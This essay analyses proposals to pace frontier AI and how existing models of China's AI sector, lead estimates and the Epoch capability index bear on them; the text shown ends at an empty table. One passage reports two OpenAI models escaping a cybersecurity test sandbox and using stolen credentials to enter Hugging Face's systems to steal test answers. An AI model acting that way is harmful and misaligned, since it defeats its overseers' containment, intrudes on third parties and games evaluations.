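# Models of China's frontier AI development and what their gaps mean for pacing AI

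## Pacing AI development and why it depends on China

In AI policy, pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building them. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lead it, and Chinese companies are some months behind. In 2026 employees of the American companies, and then some of their chief executives, began to argue publicly for pacing. They soon met the objection that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the American companies may lose their lead without making the world safer.

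### How companies build and run AI models

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the search for good values for them. Chips process huge quantities of text and code, and later practice tasks that software can mark, adjusting the weights slightly each time to improve the model's answers. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to take an AI agent through a long task. Researchers also run experiments, many of them small training runs that show which ideas are worth trying at a larger scale.

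All of this uses compute, the processing power of AI chips. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. A lab (a company or company division that trains frontier or near-frontier models) has limited compute, and it can't use the same chip to serve customers and train a new model at the same time. Several pacing proposals rely on that trade-off.

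AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The worry is that each generation of models could build the next one faster than people can check it.

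### Slowing without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explicitly says that pacing would let training and technical progress continue. Companies would take enough time to align their models (making them reliably do what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing more mechanically as a lab running its frontier research below maximum speed, for example under a cap on the compute it may use for that research, while deploying AI as before.

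A pause stops capability growth for a time. Calls for one go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In practice, the two ideas overlap. The first proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, is a temporary pause. Labs would have to spend all their compute on serving outside customers until better rules were ready. The second proposal would let training resume with limited compute. For example, at least 70 percent of a lab's compute would go to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that the lab must publish, leaving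 up to 5 percent for making models more capable. Alternatively, regulators could leave compute alone and let labs use AI in their research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The project would prefer a limit on risk, if a government could run it competently, with independent assessors estimating how much danger each company's work creates.

Longer safety testing before release does not count as pacing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology, leaves such delays out of the definition because capabilities inside the lab keep growing at the old rate. (They still affect China, since Chinese labs learn from released models.)

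Most versions of pacing also need a way to tell how fast the frontier is moving. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on a ChinaTalk podcast in September that nobody can measure this, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause".

### How pacing became a live proposal in 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where they were undergoing a cybersecurity test. To steal the test answers, they used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reported that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Antena 3.

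A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter had 1,224 signers when Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and more than 1,300 by September, according to Fortune (2026).

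Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. According to a tally quoted by Mowshowitz, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore much better evidence of what many senior people at these companies think than of what their workforces think. Some critics wanted a stronger letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter played down the danger.

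In September Amodei's essay went further than the letter: he wanted the slowing to start. He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And the Hugging Face incident had shown him a group of agents whose misbehaviour would have been catastrophic had they been more capable. Within six to twelve months, he feared, such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

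1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from outside, such as the evaluation nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for the others.
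2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify that the parties comply.

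*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) sets out a wide range of possible deals for the third step. In the most modest, governments would prohibit certain dangerous uses of AI. In more ambitious ones, they would test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, and perhaps limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a limit on the overall rate of AI development would be much harder to achieve, because a country could gain enormously by breaking it.

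He does not insist on taking the steps in order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he again rejected stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he agreed on the need to pace, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, while President Trump opposed slowing down for fear of losing the lead over China.

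### The lead as a limit

Amodei shares some of that fear, and his proposal accounts for it. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. This lead is the number of months earlier that American models reached the capability the best Chinese models have now. If American companies give up more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons for fearing this: the Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

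Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the word "lead" is too vague. A country can be ahead on benchmark scores and behind in robotics, manufacturing or the number of hospitals and factories that use AI. Drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains as well as software. He would ask about particular capabilities, such as whether one side can carry out cyberattacks that the other cannot detect or recover from, and for how long. He adds that a very large American lead has dangers too, because Beijing might decide to act before the advantage became permanent.

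This is a fair objection to the inference from better models to military domination, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a slowdown uses up time. An American official deciding how long to hold back a system with dangerous cyber abilities would still want to know how soon a Chinese lab will have a similar one.

### The Chinese labs

China's most capable models come from startups and from technology giants with large businesses elsewhere, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice on global problems.

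| Lab | Owner type | Flagship model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Technology giant (online shopping, cloud computing) | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
| ByteDance | Technology giant (TikTok) | Doubao series |
| Tencent | Technology giant (messaging, games) | Hunyuan series |
| DeepSeek | Startup, backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer | V4 series, including V4.1-Flash (September 2026) |
| Moonshot | Startup | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) |
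| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | Startup | GLM series, including GLM 5.2 |
| MiniMax | Startup | M series |

Such a list goes out of date quickly. In early September, CNAS's *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) named Kimi K3 as Moonshot's model. Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the following month (The Next Web, "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills", October 2026).

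Most of these companies publish their best models as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. Businesses outside China like these models because they are cheap and easy to adapt; CNAS lists Airbnb and Coinbase among the American users. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so any dangerous capability it has remains available. However, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's "Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals" (November 2026).

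Chinese labs lack chips more than anything else, in large part because of export controls, the American and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. The controls also stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but, as 80,000 Hours points out, those companies can rent the same chips in data centres abroad. Amodei wants to close that route, stop smuggling and protect American models from theft, and he believes that such measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. In his plan, export controls make pacing feasible because a longer lead leaves more time for safety work.

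### Three questions inside the premise

Most estimates put the American lead over China at a little over half a year. These estimates are usually based on public release dates, but ChinaTalk notes that American labs often wait months to release their strongest models, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The true lead may therefore be longer.

American labs have far more compute, which widens the gap between them and Chinese labs. Chinese labs narrow it somewhat by benefiting from going second. They can train their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), copy methods that already work, buy training data after its price has fallen, and pick up leaked secrets. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. A slowdown would not affect all these causes equally. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is a multiyear lead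 in compute, which matters more than a few months' lead in research, and a lab that slows its research still has its chips.

Amodei's limit is simplest to calculate if slower American progress would not affect Chinese progress. Suppose American labs ran at half speed for a year. They would make six months' less progress than otherwise, and if Chinese labs kept their old speed, the American lead would shrink by six months. If Chinese labs instead fell to three quarters of their old speed because they had fewer new American advances to learn from, the lead would shrink by only three months, measured in progress at the old pace. These speeds are invented for illustration, but the AI Futures Project does expect American pacing to slow China too, since there would be less capable models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with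 keeping the lead than many people think.

Both arguments concern what Chinese labs would be able to do, but it is harder to calculate what they would choose to do. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that he had to join the arms race because other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off. A lab that reasons this way might see an American slowdown as a chance to catch up, and put more money and chips into doing so.

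## What a model of China's AI sector must contain, and where existing ones fall short

Whether such a lab would catch up depends on what the extra money could buy and how much of its earlier progress it owed to American labs, which would now be moving more slowly. Estimating this requires a model of the whole Chinese AI sector, meaning a set of quantities and rules for how each affects the others. A forecaster could then change one quantity, such as the speed of American research, and see how the others respond. Many people have described the sector, but very few have built such a model.

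### The parts and how they connect

The inputs are compute, researchers, training data and money. A modeller has to count compute by source, because Chinese labs use American chips bought under licence, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented in foreign data centres, and Washington can close one of these routes without affecting the others. National totals can also overstate what the best labs have. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, describes state investment funds, state-backed labs and a national network for pooling computing power, but also lists the inefficient allocation of AI chips among companies as a form of waste.

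Each lab divides its compute between research and serving users. The number of users its chips can serve depends heavily on which AI model they run. In August 2026, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimated that 16,000 Huawei processors could handle about 24 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day if they all ran DeepSeek's V4 Flash, but only 6.9 trillion if they all ran V4 Pro. Network delays, breakdowns and uneven demand make the real figures lower.

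A model of the sector has to represent how labs turn the compute left for research into better AI models. Fist, Khan and colleagues point out in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that people outside the frontier companies poorly understand how much of the improvement comes from bigger models, better data, improved training algorithms or more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Labs used to be more open. In 2020 OpenAI published the details of GPT-3's design, training and data, and in 2022 Google published formulas relating a model's capability to its compute, data and design.

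Chinese labs also advance by following American ones. A model should represent this separately because American labs control some of what can be copied and Chinese labs choose how much to copy. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Chinese and American media gave different reasons for the ban, either fear of the White House or Zhang's view that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead.

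Once a lab deploys a model, its users provide revenue to fund the next model and data to improve it. Recursive self-improvement is a second feedback loop, and it might turn a small American lead into a large one. But Chinese labs can also use American models as research tools, so they get some of the benefit.

Companies and governments make choices at each of these points, and American policy affects those choices. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that chip controls, and doubts about continued access to proprietary models, may have raised the value of models that Chinese users can run and adapt locally. RAND notes that scarce compute also forces Chinese companies to choose between better models soon and more resilience to sanctions later.

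Analysts disagree even about the Chinese state's aim. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen many industries and services, and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at almost any mental task. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that Beijing wants both and expects deployment and frontier research to support each other. A state that wants AGI would probably react to an American slowdown quite differently from one that only wants AI to strengthen its industries and services.

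### Why a description of today is not enough

To assess pacing, a model must estimate how Chinese AI would progress if American labs moved more slowly than they do now. Today's lag isn't enough to estimate this, because it partly depends on American speed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* (October 2026) reports that some experts compare Chinese AI to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Chinese labs do depend on American ones, but the comparison exaggerates this, since Chinese labs also do their own research and would keep advancing if American labs stopped.

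The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts both sources of progress into one equation:

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta G$$

Here *a* is progress from the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. As the gap narrows there is less left to learn, so the second term shrinks. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

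$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}$$

months, where *u* is the ratio of the two terms, *δG/a*, at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the leader halts when the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. If all the follower's progress came from its own research, it catches up in six months. If half came from following the leader, the formula gives a little over eight months, and if four fifths did, about twelve. Measuring only the six-month lag wouldn't distinguish these cases, even though the leader could halt for twice as long in the last as in the first.

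In Gan's fuller version, research accelerates. The model divides the leader's compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. It also assumes that research with the same compute becomes ten times as fast over the period, because AI advances from automating only machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In this version, following accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

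Gan derived that 81 percent by taking a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement and solving for the amount of following that reconciles them. It would therefore be a mistake to quote it as a finding about China, and circular to use it to show that China would need twelve months to catch up. The figure is also sensitive to the assumed lag. In the simpler version, with the catch-up time still at twelve months, following supplies 94 percent of progress if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

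The model also represents the follower's behaviour in little detail. In the main calculations, the follower's research capacity grows at the same rate as the leader's, and it closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month however hard the leader tries to stop it. A user can change those numbers by hand, but the equations don't make the follower add chips in response to the leader slowing down. Even so, of the accounts discussed here, this model comes closest to providing a usable counterfactual.

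### Accounts that start from compute

The AI Futures Project published *Why America Wins* in spring 2025 to defend its scenario AI 2027, in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The paper estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. But its argument depends on how much compute a single project controls. Google had around 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent.

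The project then assumed that China would start to centralise in 2026 and gather two thirds of its chips into one national effort, while American chips stayed scattered among companies. The Chinese effort would have 10 percent of world compute and the leading American company 15 to 20 percent. The United States would have five times as much compute as China overall, but its leading company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese effort, and China would stay three to six months behind through 2028.

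The AI Futures Project called this assumption conservative, since relaxing it widens the American lead. In late 2026 China's best models still came from several competing companies, so the centralisation of compute had at most begun. Yet the forecast lag wasn't far off. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability score, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. If Chinese labs stayed that close without centralised compute, something else was helping them, and the obvious candidate is the advantage of following American labs. The AI Futures Project discussed leaks of research secrets, but mainly to explain why China's large supply of researchers wouldn't give it better algorithms.

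Its other argument about talent was that compute limits what researchers can do. In its forecasts, adding AIs as good as the best human researchers until the research workforce is 1,000 times larger makes progress only 25 times faster, because both people and AIs need chips to test their ideas. If so, having two to four times as many human researchers would hardly matter. However, the 25-fold figure comes from the project's own model, and no lab has tested it.

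The argument in *Why America Wins* also depends on timing. The paper puts the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, and concedes that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s. By then China might make large numbers of its own chips, though strict enforcement of export controls could delay that until late in that decade. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, puts superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2030 if governments do nothing to delay it. Pacing would push that date into years when the project expected the American advantage in chips to be weaker.

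Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, also starts from compute but puts less weight on who has the best model. In 2025, Heim, then at RAND, expected Chinese models to reach parity that year. He compared AI chips to production lines. A company with few of them can still make one flagship product, but it can't supply a large market or try out many new designs. Training a frontier model takes only a fraction of a country's chips. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many "AI workers" in laboratories, factories and offices, and Heim saw this as its real advantage.

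Whether the parity forecast failed depends on the measure used. In the Epoch AI data the gap never fell below four months, but Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported. Heim's larger argument doesn't depend on parity, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* returned to it in July 2026 after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The argument is weaker if AI is doing the research, because the quality of the best model then determines how good each AI worker is, and ten times as many workers may not make up for worse ones.

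Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds policy by sketching two futures. In one, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes off foreign data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and disrupts distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, and China doesn't roughly match the new American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese labs trail by only a few months while Chinese industry and the army adopt AI faster. The reasoning is that advantages in compute compound, because more chips allow more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and stronger AI then speeds up the next round.

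This treats the lead as something policy can change, as a pacing model must, but American research runs at full speed in both futures. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, although the lower end is close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress derives from the compute advantage alone. The company also competes with the labs it wants to restrict. Some of the measures are now in place, including tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese customers and stronger defences against distillation. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap, then between three and six months, could grow to about nine. That is the direction Anthropic expected, but the figure is a projection made soon after the changes.

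### Scorecards

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) is broader than any of these. It compares the United States and China on policy, hardware, AI models, finance, energy, social and economic effects, and military uses, and judges which is ahead in each area and how the balance is shifting. A diagram shows how the areas connect, with finance funding labs, energy powering compute, and economic growth replenishing capital. The bank concludes that the United States leads overall, but by less than most people think, and that China is gaining in areas where gains are hard to reverse.

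None of the arrows in the diagram has a number. A reader can learn that China has a growing advantage in energy, but not how many months of AI progress another hundred power stations would add. JPMorganChase acknowledges that its scorecard is a snapshot that involves judgement and simplification, and attributes some of the difficulty to governments and companies having little reason to reveal their progress or constraints.

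Scorecards generally lack a common unit. China received 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, while private investment in American AI in 2025 was more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, according to the Stanford report that Business Today summarised. There is no natural way to convert patents into dollars, so the overall verdict depends on the weights chosen for each. A scorecard is more useful if it shows whether each factor affects frontier development at all. For example, Recorded Future (2025), a security intelligence company, judged that Chinese regulation probably slows products meant for the public but is unlikely to hold back frontier research.

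Estimates of the American compute advantage also differ. The AI Futures Project puts the ratio at 5 to 1, Heim at about 10 to 1, and a study that Anthropic cites, which assumes stricter controls, at about 11 to 1. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives 16 to 1 for the two countries, while ChinaTalk gives the same figure for their leading labs. JPMorganChase puts the ratio at only 1.7 to 1, based on the electrical capacity of data centres of every kind. Part of the variation comes from different dates, and much of the rest from counting different things.

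This table shows which parts each account includes, and in what form.

| Part | AI Futures Project | Anthropic | Heim | JPMorganChase | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Compute in numbers, others in words | Compute in numbers, others in words | Compute in numbers | Several, scored | Compute, assumed values |
| Split between research and users | No | In words | In words | In words | Assumed, leader only |
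| Conversion into capability | Partly in numbers | In words | In words | In words | Equation, assumed values |
| Gains from following | In words | In words | No | In passing | Equation, inferred value |
| Deployment | No | In words | Central, rough number | Scored | No |
| Decisions | China centralises, by assumption | American policy varies | American policy, in words | In words | Simple game, assumed payoffs |
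| Feedback | From AI research, in numbers | From AI research, in words | In words | From deployment, in words | From AI research, assumed values |
| Effect of slower American progress | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### What critics find missing

In December 2026 ChinaTalk credited several groups with good work on parts of the problem, including how the United States might pace AI and how much distillation has helped China. But it found that nobody had combined this work to ask what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down. It then worked through two kinds of slowdown itself, in prose. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) had already made a similar criticism of economics, where studies of AI typically cover a single country or mechanism and systematic model-based comparisons of China and the United States are lacking.

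Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks bad evidence is the more basic trouble. In a December 2026 essay for ChinaTalk she identified three errors behind the belief that China is about to win:

- People take ambitions for achievements. Beijing calls data a strategic national asset, but the Chinese industry that supplies specialised data for the later stages of training is still at a very early stage.
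- They take resources for usable capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which doesn't help a lab that has too few advanced chips to plug in.
- They take examples for the whole. A few famous researchers have returned from America to run Chinese labs, but most of their colleagues have stayed.

These are good tests for anything that goes into a model, and they are a reason to doubt scorecards that credit national plans or total power generation. However, Qian asks separately whether talent, electricity and data could each matter during a slowdown, and inputs can also matter in combination. She grants that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, so electricity would matter more if Chinese factories began making such chips in large numbers. A slowdown of several years would leave more time for that than one of six months.

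Unexamined assumptions have already caused trouble in Washington. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), from the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group, describes a week in January 2025 when American policy swung from extreme confidence to self-doubt, although China's stock of chips can't have changed much in that time. The week began with a Commerce Department framework for controlling the global spread of AI and ended with the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) objects to the idea of a race because it treats the two countries' different goals as the same. A modeller therefore shouldn't assume that a Chinese lab or ministry wants whatever its American counterpart wants.

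### When a simple model is enough

A crude model can still settle some questions. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, uses only three levels: compute, AI models and applications. He estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years. The safety rules he defends would require companies to disclose a safety policy, not retaliate against whistleblowers, and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons. These measures cost very little compared with a training run. We don't need to know exactly how much Chinese labs gain from following US labs to see that such rules won't erase a lead of a year, or even six months.

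Simple models also let a reader see what drives the answer. Each added part that nobody can measure gives the modeller another chance to choose the result.

But pacing is a much bigger intervention than a disclosure rule. A year at half speed could use up most of the American lead, or much less of it if Chinese labs slow down too, so the outcome depends on the uncertain parts of the model.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects estimates of where the world's AI chips are, based on customs records and domestic production figures. It also includes a November 2026 study of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that has an estimated 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Such work improves the count of inputs but can't show how well a lab turns them into capability.

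Fist and colleagues want frontier companies to publish more about what produces AI progress and how far they have automated their own research, so that outsiders can model and project that progress. They would leave the technical disclosures voluntary. They also doubt that publishing general industry metrics would help China catch up, since most or all frontier companies in both countries probably understand them already. Their proposal targets American policy, so even if it succeeded, modellers would still have to infer most of what happens inside Chinese labs.

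## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

Outsiders can judge the finished models more easily, because anyone can download and test most Chinese ones, but the results differ widely. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, one popular index implied that it was about a month and a half behind the best American models, while a broader index implied about five months. In American and British government tests of hacking skill, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the strongest models managed about half the time. These results can all be right because they measure different things.

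### Turning many test scores into one

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks usually scored from 0 to 100 percent. A single benchmark isn't useful for long. Models fail nearly every task in a hard benchmark at first, but a few years later the best models pass almost all of them, so the scores no longer show which model is better.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this allows comparisons even between models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the idea to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

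$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's ability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. If *α* were 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model ten points above it should score 88 percent.

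Epoch estimates all these quantities together from the observed scores. A model gets a high ECI for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

The curve flattens towards the top, so a benchmark that a model has nearly mastered reveals little about its ability. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* uses a toy version of the index to estimate that a score of 50 percent on one very hard mathematics test implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent implies 176, give or take 4. The curve is about five times flatter at 95 percent than at 50, so the same noise in the score produces about five times the uncertainty in ability.

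Until November 2026, Epoch used the single set of values that best fitted the scores. It estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting the index many times on random resamples of the data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry then moved the index to a Bayesian model. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity and updates it using the scores, so every AI model gets a range of likely abilities instead of a single best fit. Epoch switched because, in its view, the new method justifies the uncertainty estimates better and allows direct comparisons between models. The gaps below all predate the change.

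### Turning scores into months

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then drops at once. The seven-month average covers data up to December 2025. The longest gap, 14 months, came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

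DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. The first American models to score higher were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, so V3.2 was 229 days behind, or about 7.5 months. But the interval around V3.2's score ran from 141.0 to 147.2, and the two ends give very different estimates of the lag. The table shows the same calculation for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, using a later set of Epoch scores.

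| Chinese model | Score used | First American model above it | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 December 2025) | 141.0 (low end) | o1, 17 December 2024 | 11.5 |
| | 144.6 (central) | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 7.5 |
| | 147.2 (high end) | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 148.4 (low end) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
| | 151.6 (central) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
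| | 159.3 (high end) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | None (three days ahead) |

The ranges are wide partly because the calculation treats the American scores as exact. Kimi K2.6's interval extends nearly eight points above its central score but only three below. American models of the same period have similarly lopsided intervals, such as GPT-5.5 Pro's, which runs from 155.8 to 167.5. If the index underrates one recent model, it probably underrates the others too, so Kimi K2.6 is much less likely to have matched GPT-5.5 Pro than the table suggests.

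Epoch AI allowed for these shared errors in May 2026, when it compared open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models were Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of China with America. Epoch compared each pair of models within the same bootstrap resample and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 percent of the resamples. By this test, the average gap from January to May was four months. The gap was six months when Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher.

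A third calculation from the same data puts the open models behind by about seven months of frontier progress. Their scores were 8 points lower on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in 2024. The four-month figure is the most favorable to the open models.

### Looking back and looking forward

All these gaps look backward: they ask when the leader had the capability that the follower has now. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blogger's analysis of Kimi K3, distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, which asks how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. If the follower is *V* points behind, and the leader and follower gain *s*<sub>L</sub> and *s*<sub>F</sub> points a year, then in years

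$$\text{backward gap} = \frac{V}{s_L}, \qquad \text{forward gap} = \frac{V}{s_F}$$

The backward and forward gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If the leader is 8 points ahead and gains 14 points a year, it passed the follower's current level about seven months ago, which is the backward gap. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will take nearly ten months to reach the leader's current level, which is the forward gap. The forward gap matters more for holding back a dangerous system, but it requires a forecast, while the backward gap depends only on past progress.

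Real progress comes in jumps, which can separate the two further. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3 from the first benchmark results. That score put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, or about six months behind on fitted trend lines. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026 but shared only with selected organisations. Epoch had no score for it, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with an interval from 158 to 166.

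On the overall Chinese trend, a Chinese model would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. The trends of the two fastest Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai, imply a gap of just under nine months. Mythos Preview had no effect on K3's backward gap, because K3 wasn't close to it. A large American jump therefore shows up in a backward gap only later, as months pass without a Chinese model matching it.

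### What other tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. CAISI uses item response theory to combine benchmarks, much as Epoch does. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

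On hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI agreed about short, narrow tasks, but on long simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. The gap doesn't seem to have narrowed further since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking.

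| Source | Test | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
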